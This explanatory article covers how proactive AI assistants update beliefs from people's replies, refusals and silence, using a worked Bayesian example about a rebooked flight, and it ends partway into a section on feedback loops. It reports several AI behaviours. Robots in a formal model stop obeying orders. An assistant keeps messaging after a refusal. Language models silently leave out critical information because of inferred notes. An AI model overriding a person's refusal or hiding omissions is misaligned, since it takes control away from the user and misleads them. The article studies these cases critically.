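# How AI Systems Learn from People's Responses to Their Messages

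## What a system can observe after it sends a message

Many computer systems contact people without waiting for a request. A phone displays a notification, a health app suggests a walk, or an assistant built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) sends a message asking for a decision. Some of these systems also learn about a person from a reply, a refusal or silence, and use this to decide what to send later, when to send it and through which channel. Most of the research comes from work on phone notifications, health prompts and recommender systems, which select songs, films or products for each user.

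Assistants that write first are now consumer products. OpenAI began previewing one such feature, ChatGPT Pulse, in September 2025, according to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025). By December 2026, ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide could use another OpenAI product, dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots as assistants that learn what matters to a user and help before the user asks.

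Suppose an airline has cancelled Maya's flight and rebooked her on a later one. Her assistant needs her to decide by the end of the day whether to keep the new seat or look for another. It can write to her by work chat at midday or by text message. Each message to one person, with its time, channel and wording, is an *attempt*. Whatever the system observes afterwards, including silence, is the *outcome*.

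### From one attempt to the next

The assistant starts with an estimate of how Maya will respond to each option, perhaps based on earlier messages to her or on other people's records. It uses this estimate to choose a first attempt, such as a one-line question by work chat at midday. It sends the message and records the outcome, such as a reply at 12:20 or no reply all afternoon. It then updates its estimates and uses them to choose its next step, which might be a text message, different wording, a later hour, or no further message.

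No single moment marks the absence of a reply, so a designer has to set a deadline after which the system records a *non-response*. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2017), a survey of the research, describes a study of some 200 million phone notifications to 40,000 people, who dealt with most of them within a few minutes. A one-hour deadline would probably suit such notifications. But Maya may need more than an hour to check a hotel booking before she can choose a flight, and the same deadline would record a non-response while she was still working on her answer.

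### Two models

The assistant revises two models, each of which is just a set of estimates. The *preference model* estimates what Maya wants, including whether she wants the assistant to contact her about this matter at all. The *effectiveness model* estimates which times, channels and wordings reach her and get a useful response.

Maya may want to know about the flight but never see the message because she closes work chat over lunch. Or she may see it but not want it because she has already settled things with the airline. The assistant observes silence in both cases. If it kept a single score for "messages to Maya about flights", that score would fall by the same amount either way. But it would be sensible to text her if she missed the question, and to send nothing if she has dealt with it.

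The response rate alone cannot show whether a person is missing messages or seeing them and choosing not to respond. The chance of a response is roughly the chance that the person sees the message multiplied by the chance that she responds once she has seen it. If Maya has answered half of the assistant's work chat messages, she may have seen them all and answered only the ones she cared about, or she may have seen only half and answered each one. To distinguish these cases, the assistant needs another source of evidence, such as a second channel, a read receipt or a direct question.

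The closest published parallel comes from recommender systems. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) treats a click as a sign that a person likes an item, but notes that a missing click has at least two explanations, since the person may have seen the item and passed it over or never seen it. The paper's model therefore gives each pair of user and item a hidden variable for exposure, meaning whether the user came across the item, and estimates preference only for cases where exposure took place. When someone who loves a band has not played one of its songs, the model attributes this mainly to lack of exposure and hardly lowers its estimate of her taste for the song. Information about a user's circumstances, such as where she lives, improves the estimate of exposure. If a New Yorker has not visited a restaurant, that is better evidence about her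 tastes when the restaurant is in New York than when it is in Las Vegas, because she is more likely to have come across it.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on music listening, clicks on scientific papers, bookmarks and visits to venues, and it matched or beat the leading earlier method on all four. The model had to infer what people had seen from the same records of behaviour it used to infer what they wanted, so better recommendations only indirectly support separating the two. Still, the result suggests that separating them is useful even when a system cannot observe both.

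*Receptivity* is a person's readiness to take in and act on a message at a given moment. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a paper on assistants that take the initiative, cites research that ties receptivity to the message's content and source and the person's past engagement, as well as to whether the moment is convenient. Mehrotra and Musolesi describe a small experiment that compared the effects of content and timing. Eleven people received six notifications a day, half on topics they had rated as interesting and half on topics they had rated as dull. Some notifications arrived at times they had named as suitable and some at other times. They were more receptive to the interesting topics, and the timing made no significant difference. Eleven people are too few to show that timing is unimportant, but a system that attributed every ignored message to bad timing would clearly miss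 other causes, such as a dull topic.

### The possible outcomes

After the message about the flight, the assistant might observe a reply, an action without a reply, a correction, a dismissal, a refusal, silence, or Maya switching its messages off.

A reply is the easiest outcome to interpret. If Maya writes that she will keep the new seat, the message reached her by that channel and she was willing to deal with it, though she may still have found it a nuisance. Mehrotra and Musolesi report that social pressure makes people answer personal messages faster, especially where the sender can see when they were last online. The same pressure may or may not apply to messages from an assistant, but a system could not tell from response times alone whether someone answered gladly or out of obligation.

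Maya may also accept the seat in the airline's app without replying to the assistant. If the assistant has access to the booking, it would see that she accepted; otherwise it would record only that she didn't reply. Even with access, it could not be sure that its message prompted her, since the airline has presumably emailed her as well.

A recipient who replies with a correction ("I'm travelling on Friday, not Thursday") has read the message closely enough to find a mistake. The system learns the correct fact, but not whether she wanted the message. Corrections do not necessarily signal annoyance. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week study of twelve graduate students who received messages about their plans each morning and evening from an agent called PITCH. The students corrected the agent's assumptions, but also took up suggestions they found useful.

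Swiping a notification away without opening it is some evidence that the person didn't want the content. According to Mehrotra and Musolesi, people mostly dismiss notifications they find irrelevant or dull, such as game invitations and marketing. But Maya may have dismissed one because she had read all she needed in the preview or was about to walk into a meeting. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) warns designers not to treat every dismissal as a permanent preference. The same wearer may want detailed guidance while learning a task and only an occasional reminder later.

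A refusal is an instruction as well as evidence. A user who writes "Don't message me about this" is telling the assistant to stop, but "this" could mean the flight, all travel, or work chat during lunch. The system's designers decide how strictly a refusal limits it. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined the code of twelve open-source projects, including AI companions, task assistants and components for building them. Some systems enforced limits in program code, while others only included them in written instructions to the language model, so compliance depended on the model. Companion systems tended to store refusals in their records of the relationship. The study examined the code without running it, so it can show what these designs permit but not how often a companion writes again after a refusal.

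Silence has the widest range of causes. In conversation between people, the psychologist Herbert Clark counted a failure to acknowledge someone as an implicit refusal. Mehrotra and Musolesi report that McFarlane and Latorella later objected that this assumes the person noticed. A person may not notice a message on a screen, may see it but not understand what it asks, or may understand it and decide not to respond. Abbas and colleagues found that their students sometimes disengaged from the agent, but a last message can also go unanswered because nobody has anything left to say. When the cause is unclear, a system may rely on its designer's assumptions. For example, Feng and colleagues note that a companion may be configured to treat a user's silence as a reason to write again.

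If Maya switches the messages off, that is strong evidence that she finds them not worth having, because doing so takes some effort. The evidence is coarse, though, since one irritating kind of message can lead a person to silence a whole app. Switching them off also prevents the assistant from learning anything more through that channel, including whether she would have welcomed news of a cancelled flight. Leaving messages on is poor evidence of wanting them. An interviewee in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) ignored an app's notifications and knew how to turn them off, but blamed laziness for not having done so.

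### Behaviour, stated preference and benefit

Much of this evidence is *implicit feedback*, which comes from behaviour, such as opening or ignoring a message, rather than from stated judgements. Designers rely on it because it is plentiful. Few people rate things, as *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, while everyone who uses a service generates data through clicks and purchases. However, these data are noisy, because a click may be accidental and a purchase may be a present for someone else.

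People's stated preferences can diverge from their behaviour. In a trial of PrefMiner, a phone program that Mehrotra and Musolesi describe, the program derived rules from how people had handled past notifications (roughly, "this person does not want this kind of message in this place") and then asked them to approve each rule. Users accepted 57% of the 179 rules.

People also change their behaviour to influence the system. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some deliberately clicked on posts to get more of the same, or skipped posts quickly to get fewer. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that people adopt because they expect the algorithm to treat it as a signal. Maya could ignore the midday messages on purpose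 so that the assistant would learn to stop. But if it concluded that she was away from her desk, it would switch to text messages, the opposite of what she intended.

A response also doesn't show that a message did the person good. Mehrotra and Musolesi give the example of someone who reads emails on a phone while driving. A system that learned only from responses would treat driving as a good time to message this person. Less dangerous cases are probably common. Maya may answer at once in the middle of difficult work, and the assistant will record a success even though she spends the next few minutes finding her place again. Similarly, *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* notes that a person may accept a suggestion without benefiting from it.

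### Belief as a matter of degree

Most outcomes have several possible explanations, so a system does better to keep track of more than one and give each a probability. A probability here is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the evidence so far supports a statement such as "Maya wants messages about this flight".

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising such numbers. It begins with the belief held before the outcome, called the prior. For each explanation, the system estimates how probable the outcome would be if that explanation were true, and multiplies the prior by that probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new beliefs, called the posterior, become the prior for the next attempt. The update shifts probability toward explanations that made the outcome more likely, and an outcome that was equally likely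 under every explanation changes nothing. If Maya's calendar shows a meeting at midday, silence on work chat is likely whether or not she wants the message, so the preference model should barely change. Silence after she has opened a text message is more likely if she doesn't want it than if she does, so the preference model should change more.

A system can use beliefs of this kind to decide whether to write. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) describes a system that used a person's calendar, the time of day, sounds in the office and computer activity to estimate what the person was attending to. A separate program used the text of an incoming email to estimate how much harm a delay in reading it would do. The system sent an alert when the expected benefit of the person knowing now, rather than when they would have looked anyway, outweighed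 the expected disruption of interrupting them. If Maya opens work chat every half hour, an alert reaches her at most half an hour sooner. That is worth little for a decision due this evening but a great deal for a flight that leaves at two. But the calculation needs an estimate of how disruptive an interruption would be for her, which a record of her replies does not supply.

Evidence on how well systems learn from people's responses comes from formal models, laboratory experiments, randomised field trials (which assign people or messages to different treatments by chance), tests on chat logs and simulated users, and studies of assistants already in use.

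## How a reply, a refusal or silence should change the system's beliefs

At midday the assistant asks Maya by work chat whether she wants to keep her new seat, and by mid-afternoon she has not replied. She may not want the message, or it may not have reached her. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation given her silence, but someone must first estimate how likely each explanation was beforehand and how likely silence would be under each. The numbers for Maya are invented, but the same arithmetic works with any others.

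### Silence after a work chat message

Before the assistant sends anything, its preference model gives a 0.6 probability that Maya wants messages like this one, and its effectiveness model gives a 0.5 probability that a midday chat message reaches her. The assistant treats the two as independent, so learning that she wants the message would not change its estimate of whether chat reaches her.

The system also needs the chance of a reply in each case. If Maya wants the message and it reaches her, the chance is 0.8. If she wants it but it misses her at midday, the chance is 0.1, since she may still see it before the deadline. If she doesn't want it but it reaches her, the chance is 0.2, perhaps because she replies out of politeness. If she doesn't want it and it misses her, the chance is 0.05. The system subtracts each chance from 1 to get the chance of silence, then multiplies that by the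 case's prior to get the case's weight after the silence.

| Case | Prior | Chance of silence | Prior × chance | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants messages, chat reaches her | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.088 |
| Wants messages, chat misses her | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.397 |
| Doesn't want them, chat reaches her | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.235 |
| Doesn't want them, chat misses her | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.279 |

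The products add up to 0.68, the overall chance of silence, and dividing each product by 0.68 gives the last column. Adding the last-column values for the two cases in which Maya wants the messages gives a probability of 0.49, down from 0.6. Adding those for the two cases in which chat reaches her gives 0.32, down from 0.5. So the silence is evidence against both statements, but stronger evidence against chat reaching her.

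A simpler assistant assumes that every message it sends arrives, so it considers only two cases. Either she wants the message and stays silent, which has a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or she doesn't want it and stays silent, which has a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that she wants the message falls from 0.6 to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27. Both assistants started from the same belief about her wishes and saw the same silence, so their conclusions differ only because the first allowed for a lost message.

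The gap widens if both assistants send another chat message at midday the next day and again get no reply. The simpler one's estimate drops to about 0.09, and it has nearly concluded that Maya wants to be left alone. The careful one's estimate drops only from 0.49 to 0.45, because it already suspected that chat wasn't reaching her and so largely expected another silence there.

Recommender systems use a simpler version of this calculation. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) treats the chance of a click as θ, the chance that someone sees the item, times γ, the chance that it is relevant to her. The system observes neither θ nor γ. *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the same assumption to derive the probability that someone saw an item she did not click, which is θ(1 − γ) / (1 − θγ). Maya's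 priors give 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.29. This is a little below the 0.32 above because the formula doesn't account for polite replies or messages found late.

All of these calculations assume that being reached and being interested are independent once the system has accounted for everything it knows about the person and the item. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) says this assumption is rarely satisfied in practice. For example, Maya may close work chat at lunch because she doesn't want anyone to contact her then. Suppose the priors stay at 0.6 and 0.5, but the chance of both being true is 0.4 instead of the 0.3 that independence implies. The same silence then lowers "wants" to 0.42. A designer who wrongly assumes independence can therefore be off by several percentage points after a single message, and couldn't detect the error from the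 record of replies.

### A reply to the text message

The assistant next sends Maya a text message, which in this example is certain to reach her. She replies to a text with probability 0.8 if she wants such messages and 0.2 if she doesn't. This time she replies. The assistant multiplies the last column of the table by these probabilities and rescales the results. The probability that she wants the messages rises to about 0.79, and the probability that midday chat reaches her falls again, from 0.32 to about 0.24.

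Maya's reply by text lowers the probability that work chat reached her, because it changes the likely explanation for her silence at midday. If she doesn't want the messages, her silence is unsurprising even if she saw the question, and the assistant puts the probability that chat reached her at 0.46. If she does want them, she would probably have answered a question she had seen, so the probability is only 0.18. The reply by text makes it more likely that she wants the messages, which moves the assistant's overall estimate towards 0.18. Statisticians call this explaining away, where evidence for one cause of an event lowers the probability of another.

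If Maya had ignored the text as well, "wants" would have dropped to 0.19 and "chat reaches her" would have risen from 0.32 to 0.40, because lack of interest would explain both silences.

To make such inferences, the assistant has to store the probabilities of all four cases. If it kept only the two summary figures after the first silence, 0.49 and 0.32, the reply would still raise "wants" to 0.79, but the estimate for chat would not change. The simpler assistant does worse. If it had sent a text and received a reply, the reply would have cancelled out the silence and returned its belief to exactly 0.6, leaving it no reason to prefer text messages next time.

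### When to send another message

At a probability of 0.49, the system still has to decide whether another message is worth the risk of annoying Maya. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for such choices that designers still use. The rule considers four outcomes, because the system may or may not act and the person may or may not want the action. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good it is for the person. The expected utility of acting is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that she does and doesn't want the action. The expected utility of not acting is calculated the same way. The system should act when acting has the higher expected utility.

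Sending a message and sending nothing are equally good when the probability that the message is wanted equals a threshold. If a wanted message gains g compared with sending nothing, and an unwanted one loses c, the threshold is c / (c + g). Suppose a wanted message to Maya gains 3 and an unwanted one loses 2. The threshold is then 2 / 5, or 0.4. After the midday silence, the careful assistant's probability is 0.49, so it sends the text message. The simpler assistant's is 0.27, so it stops and doesn't learn that Maya would have answered.

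Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When someone opened an email, LookOut used the text to estimate how likely the person was to want to look at the calendar or arrange a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, and opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment if it was high. For probabilities in between, it asked whether the person wanted help. Asking usually does less harm than acting when the person doesn't want help, but less good when they do, so it tends to be the best choice in the middle of the range. The rule therefore has two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

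The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is deep in another task. If that raised the harm of an unwanted message to Maya from 2 to 4, the threshold would rise to 0.57 and even the careful assistant would not write. A person in a hurry loses more if she doesn't get help she wants. If Maya's flight left that evening and the benefit of a wanted message were 6, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and even the simpler assistant would write. LookOut's users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

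LookOut also had to handle people who did not respond. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud. If the user said "no" or "go away", it nodded and disappeared. If she said nothing, it waited, apologised and left, and it waited longer when the program estimated a higher probability that she wanted help. Horvitz's paper describes the design and some timing data from several users, but it does not report a trial of whether people were better off with these thresholds than without them.

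The decision about Maya is only as good as the numbers used to make it. If the assistant had started with a probability above about 0.75 that chat reaches her, with everything else the same, the midday silence would have lowered "wants" below 0.4 and the assistant would have stopped, as the simpler one did. A designer who overestimates the chance that messages are delivered will therefore build an assistant that behaves much like the simpler one.

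The rule extends to several channels. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003), in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, describe the Notification Platform, which weighed benefit against disruption as Horvitz's earlier alerting system did, but separately for each device and each kind of alert. It reduced the benefit for any detail lost on a small screen and for the chance that the alert would not get through. It then chose the option with the highest net benefit, or sent nothing if every result was negative. This is where the effectiveness model earns its keep. After the silence, a second chat message to Maya has only about one chance in three of reaching her at midday, so a text is the better bet. (A bandit algorithm such as Thompson sampling would still try chat now and then, in case the estimate is wrong.)

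### Hidden states and the value of waiting

Horvitz's rule compares writing with not writing at a single moment. But an assistant can write now, in an hour or tomorrow, and each message changes what it knows and perhaps how Maya feels about the next one. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats these choices as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions without seeing the full state of the world.

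The hidden state in their model includes the progress of the task, the person's goals and preferences, how urgently she needs help, how easily she can be interrupted, and outcomes that she would endorse in the long run. At each step the system can stay silent, ask, offer help or act. If it does anything other than stay silent, it also chooses the content and the channel. It then observes the outcome, which the paper calls feedback. In slightly simplified form, the belief update is:

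b′(s′) ∝ Z(o, f | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

b(s) is the old probability of state s, and T is the chance that s turns into a new state s′ after action a. Z is the chance of the new observation o and the feedback f if s′ is the true state. The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The system first works out how the state may have changed since the last update, then weights each possible new state by how likely it made the observation and feedback. The calculation for Maya is a small example, with four states, reply chances in place of Z, and a T that keeps the state unchanged between midday and the text message.

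In this model, staying silent has its own value because a system that waits can still write later with better information. Tang and colleagues therefore have the system intervene only if the best available action is worth more than staying silent when all later opportunities are counted.

Suppose the assistant will be able to see Maya's booking at four o'clock, which will show whether she still has a decision to make and so wants the message. By then she has less time to act, so a wanted message gains 2 instead of 3. Texting at once is worth 0.485 × 3 − 0.515 × 2, or about 0.43, which is better than never writing. But if the assistant waits, it will write only if she needs the message, which is worth 0.485 × 2, or about 0.97. It should therefore wait, even though the probability that she wants the message is above the threshold. If it couldn't see the booking, it would learn nothing by waiting,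 and a text at four would be worth slightly less than nothing, so it should text at once.

The Notification Platform used a simple form of waiting that Horvitz and colleagues call bounded deferral. A device had to deliver each message before its deadline, and until then it looked for a good moment to interrupt.

Waiting can also keep a person willing to follow later messages. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a person who makes a series of decisions with an adviser that is never wrong. On her own, she gets every familiar decision right but only 30% of unfamiliar ones. Each piece of advice she didn't need makes her less likely to follow the next, while advice that saves her from a mistake makes her more likely to. The adviser cannot see how engaged she is and has to infer it. In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, she got 85% right with constant advice and 77% with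 none. With an adviser that planned ahead and kept quiet on familiar decisions, she got 91% right.

The gain was smaller in a wider set of simulations, at 86.6% compared with 83.6% for constant advice, and it disappeared when the simulated person also made frequent mistakes on familiar tasks. Steyvers and Mayer tested no people, so the 91% is a result of their assumptions, not evidence of how people respond to redundant advice. It is plausible that people tune out after unneeded messages, but design depends on how much they do so, which a simulation cannot measure.

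The evidence for assistants in general is no more advanced. Tang and colleagues reviewed thirteen representative test sets and studies of systems that take the initiative, and none used a comparison that could show the long-term effect of intervening.

### Permission and refusal

So far, everything Maya does has changed a probability. Tang and colleagues keep the *permission record* out of this process. It lists what she has authorised, for what purpose and until when. The record changes only when a verified event shows that she has given consent, changed its scope or withdrawn it, and never through ordinary acceptance.

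If Maya accepts ten of the assistant's seat suggestions in a row, the preference model can reasonably assign a probability of 0.95 to her liking the next one. The permission record does not change, because she could have turned down each suggestion and has not agreed to let the assistant rebook flights without asking. Predicting that she would consent does not give the assistant permission. If the assistant thinks that permission would be useful, it can ask her for it.

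Tang and colleagues remove unauthorised actions from the list of options before the system compares them, so a large benefit cannot override the record either. They also remove actions that carry too high a risk of severe harm. If a designer instead subtracted a penalty for acting without permission, the system would act whenever it estimated that the benefit was larger than the penalty, and its estimate might be wrong.

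An explicit refusal needs the same treatment. Suppose that Maya has answered dozens of flight messages and the assistant is 95% sure that she wants them. She then writes, "Don't message me about this." Suppose too that people who want such messages write this one time in ten, because they are having a bad day or mean something narrower, and that people who don't want them write it six times in ten. Bayes' rule lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.76, still well above the threshold of 0.4, so an assistant that treated the refusal as one more piece of evidence would keep messaging her. She would have to refuse twice before it stopped, which is plainly unacceptable even though the arithmetic is correct.

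*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this conflict in a formal model. A person gives a robot orders but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot can treat her orders as evidence about what she wants, then do what it estimates is best for her. If its model of her is right, it can expect to do at least as well this way as by simply obeying. But as it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action anyway.

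Milli and colleagues showed how much the proviso matters in simulations with ten possible actions, each with ten features that the person might care about. When they removed some of the features from the robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and could end up doing worse than if it had just followed orders. The same might happen with Maya. She may refuse midday messages because she shares her screen in meetings and her colleagues can read them. If the assistant's model covers only topics, times and channels, it can't represent this reason, and the assistant will treat her refusal as a slip by someone who usually likes flight messages.

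Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey a first batch of orders regardless, and work out whether it would have followed each of them on its own estimate. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They expect robots to do better eventually by judging for themselves when to follow orders, but advise that for now robots should "err on the side of obedience".

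*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference to the human a separate goal that does not depend on the robot's uncertainty. It ranks this goal strictly above doing the task well, so no amount of success at the task can make up for overriding a person. Nayebi also proves that deferring to people and benefiting them are logically independent. For example, an assistant could respect all of Maya's refusals and still send her useless messages about everything else.

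When a person refuses messages, the case for obeying is stronger than the case against, though obeying can be a mistake. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not let a child switch it to manual by accident, and Maya might refuse flight messages in March and miss a cancellation in June. But if the assistant wrongly stays silent, Maya can still hear from the airline, and she can lift the refusal whenever she likes. If it wrongly continues, she can stop it only by switching it off, and then she loses the messages she did want. Some robots revise their estimate after a refusal and ask again, but a person who has asked for no more messages has also refused to be asked again.

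It is harder to tell what a refusal covers. "No thanks" to a particular seat is an ordinary rejection that the assistant should add to its preference model, while "Don't message me about this" withdraws permission to send messages on the subject. If the wording is ambiguous, the assistant can stop first and clarify the scope the next time Maya writes to it. Continuing to message her until it had verified her refusal would defeat the purpose of the rule, even if it technically complied.

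People seem to separate judging a system's decision from deciding whether that judgement should affect what it does in future. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) reports that participants made this distinction in a study of SpotMe, an assistant that decides for itself when to join in. A "wrong" button that changes all later behaviour without telling the user merges the two. The assistant's silence can also be ambiguous to people. Before they looked at SpotMe's log of its decisions, some participants could not tell whether it had chosen to stay quiet or had not reacted yet.

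An assistant that stores its memories as text can easily confuse what a person said with what it inferred. In experiments for *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user mentioned in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Models from five families wrote this into their notes in 78 to 100% of cases. When a note of this kind later led a model to leave out critical information, the answer contained no sign of the omission 75 to 94% of the time. The range was similar, 78 to 96%, for preferences that users had stated outright. Nobody had asked these models to leave anything out. If the assistant inferred that Maya prefers few messages and stored this next to her instructions, she might never learn why it had stopped telling her about cancellations.

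### When people change

The calculation for Maya assumed that her wishes and habits stay the same, but over months they will change. She may change jobs and keep work chat open all day, or stop travelling. Old evidence then becomes misleading, and the more of it the system has, the longer it takes to adjust.

A common remedy is to give old outcomes less weight. Suppose that Maya answered twenty messages in a row in the spring and has ignored the last five. If every message counts equally, her response rate is 80%. If each message instead counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, the rate is 33%, which is a better guide to what she will do tomorrow. Discounting also makes the estimate noisier. At this rate, all the evidence together never counts for more than five fresh messages, so one busy week can swing the result. No discount rate is right for everyone, and the effectiveness model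 probably needs a faster one than the preference model, because people's working hours tend to change more often than what they care about.

The decision model by Tang and colleagues represents change with T, the chance that one state turns into another. If there is a one in ten chance each month that Maya's wishes have reversed, then with no new evidence, a belief of 0.79 that she wants flight messages falls to 0.73 after one month and 0.58 after six. It approaches 0.5, where the system treats both possibilities as equally likely. The same drift would lead the simpler assistant to write again in the fourth month, when its belief of 0.27 would have climbed back above the threshold of 0.4.

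Letting evidence fade over time is sensible after silence but wrong after a refusal. If the assistant stored "Don't message me about this" as evidence, it would fade like everything else, and the messages would start again a few months later even though Maya had not withdrawn her refusal. A refusal stored in a permission record lasts until she changes it or an expiry date she agreed to passes.

Researchers have built both kinds of model, though mostly for other purposes. *Where and What* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to infer what a shopper is looking for, and includes a term for how preferences shift between turns of the conversation. *Robust and continuous machine learning of usage habits to adapt digital interfaces* (2025) learns which menu items a person uses, and in simulation its method handled both constant and changing habits. A menu keeps producing evidence because its user keeps choosing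 from it, whereas an assistant that has stopped writing to Maya gets no replies from her. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback, meaning that the system sees how people respond when it intervenes but can't see whether they needed help when it stays silent. They add that saving new events to memory, which many assistants now do, does not show that a system adapts well when preferences change.

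### Starting estimates for a new user

On Maya's first day the assistant has no record of her, so the obvious source for the 0.6 and the 0.5 is other people. For example, LookOut's developers first trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it then kept learning from what its own user did.

A simple method is to treat other people's records as imaginary messages to the new user. If 60% of people welcome flight messages, the assistant can start as though it had already sent Maya ten and she had welcomed six. One unwelcome message lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 6 / 11, or about 0.55. After forty real messages, of which she welcomed eight, the estimate is 14 / 50, or 0.28, which is much closer to her own rate of 0.2 than to the starting estimate. The choice of ten is a judgement about how alike people are. If they differ a lot, a smaller number lets the system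 learn faster about someone unusual.

Other people's records can also show which preferences go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system built to work out how a new user likes questions answered. CAPE learns from other users' complete profiles that, for example, people who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too. It then asks the new user a few questions, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each answer, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about.

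The test covered medical, mathematical, social and everyday reasoning, with 50 simulated users for each problem. A typical user cared about only two to four of the 20 to 30 things that might matter, so most questions chosen at random would have been wasted. After at most five questions, CAPE's answers matched the users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a language model that had learned by trial and error what to ask. CAPE's model of preferences had about 12,000 adjustable numbers, compared with the language model's 8 billion. Bose and colleagues conclude that knowing how preferences are related matters far more for this task than the size of the model. The same approach might work for contact preferences (people who dislike midday messages may also dislike phone calls), but CAPE dealt with the style of answers, and the simulated users never had to decide whether to reply.

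Starting from the average works badly for people who are far from it. Someone who hates notifications will get too many in the first weeks, and she may leave before the system learns her preference.

### When to ask

Sometimes it is better to ask Maya what she wants than to infer it from her replies and silences. The value of asking depends on what the assistant would do without an answer. If the probability that she wants the full message is 0.49, the assistant would send it, with a 0.51 chance of an unwanted interruption, which counts as a loss of 2. A question that settled the matter would avoid that risk, so it is worth about 1.03 before subtracting the burden of asking. At 0.95, the assistant would also send the message, but an answer is worth only 0.10 because the message is very probably wanted. At 0.05, it would stay silent, and an answer is worth 0.15. Asking is worth most at the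 threshold between sending and staying silent, where the assistant is least sure what to do.

An answer is useful to the system only if it could change the decision. Asking Maya which airline she likes best might teach the assistant a lot about her, but if it would send the same message whatever she said, the question only takes up her time. Tang and colleagues state formally that an answer cannot have positive value as information if it would not change the system's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions.

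*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a method called REVOIR for language model assistants. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates how the user would answer a possible question and how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

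In a test on cooking tasks, simulated users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of these preferences, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a test on ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty in general gave answers nearly as accurate as REVOIR's, but with one of the language models they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

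Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the users correct a wrong answer afterwards. REVOIR then asked less, since it could act on its best guess and rely on a correction if the guess was wrong. The other methods did not make this adjustment. For Maya, asking less makes sense when a mistake is easy to undo. She can fix a draft email to the airline in seconds, so the assistant has little need to ask before writing one, but it has more reason to ask before giving up her seat, because she may not get it back.

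Language models do not make these choices well by themselves. In the same tests, an ordinary reasoning model asked fewer questions when it was set to reason for longer, and it seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer. Asking can also make answers worse. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer would have.

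The best question depends on what the system is unsure about. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for assistants that take the initiative, suggests asking a general question when the system's estimate rests mainly on what other people want, and asking about the present situation when the system knows the person's usual preference but not what she is doing. If a sensor has temporarily stopped working, the system should wait for another reading instead of asking. In Maya's first week, the assistant might ask, "Do you want to hear about flight changes?" Once it knows that she usually wants to hear about them, it might ask, "Have you already sorted out Thursday's flight?"

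A question can go unanswered like any other message, but REVOIR assumes that the user answers every question. If the assistant had asked Maya by work chat at midday whether she wanted messages about flights, she probably would not have seen the question either.

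## Feedback loops that arise when a system learns from its own messages

An assistant that learns from Maya's responses also determines which responses it sees. If it writes only in the mornings, it learns only how she responds in the mornings. Over months, its messages may also change how she responds, or even what she wants. Researchers call it a *feedback loop* when a system's messages shape the data or the person it then learns from. Applying Bayes' rule correctly to every outcome it sees does not prevent a system from settling into the wrong habit.

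### Lock-in

Suppose Maya answers 40% of the messages she gets in the morning and 60% of those she gets in the evening. The assistant has no data on this, so it starts with a uniform prior for each time of day, treating every reply rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its estimate of each rate is then (replies + 1) / (messages + 2). It sends one message at each time, and Maya answers only the morning one. The estimates are now 2/3 for mornings and 1/3 for evenings, which wrongly ranks mornings above evenings. Among people with Maya's habits, 16% would give the assistant this misleading start.

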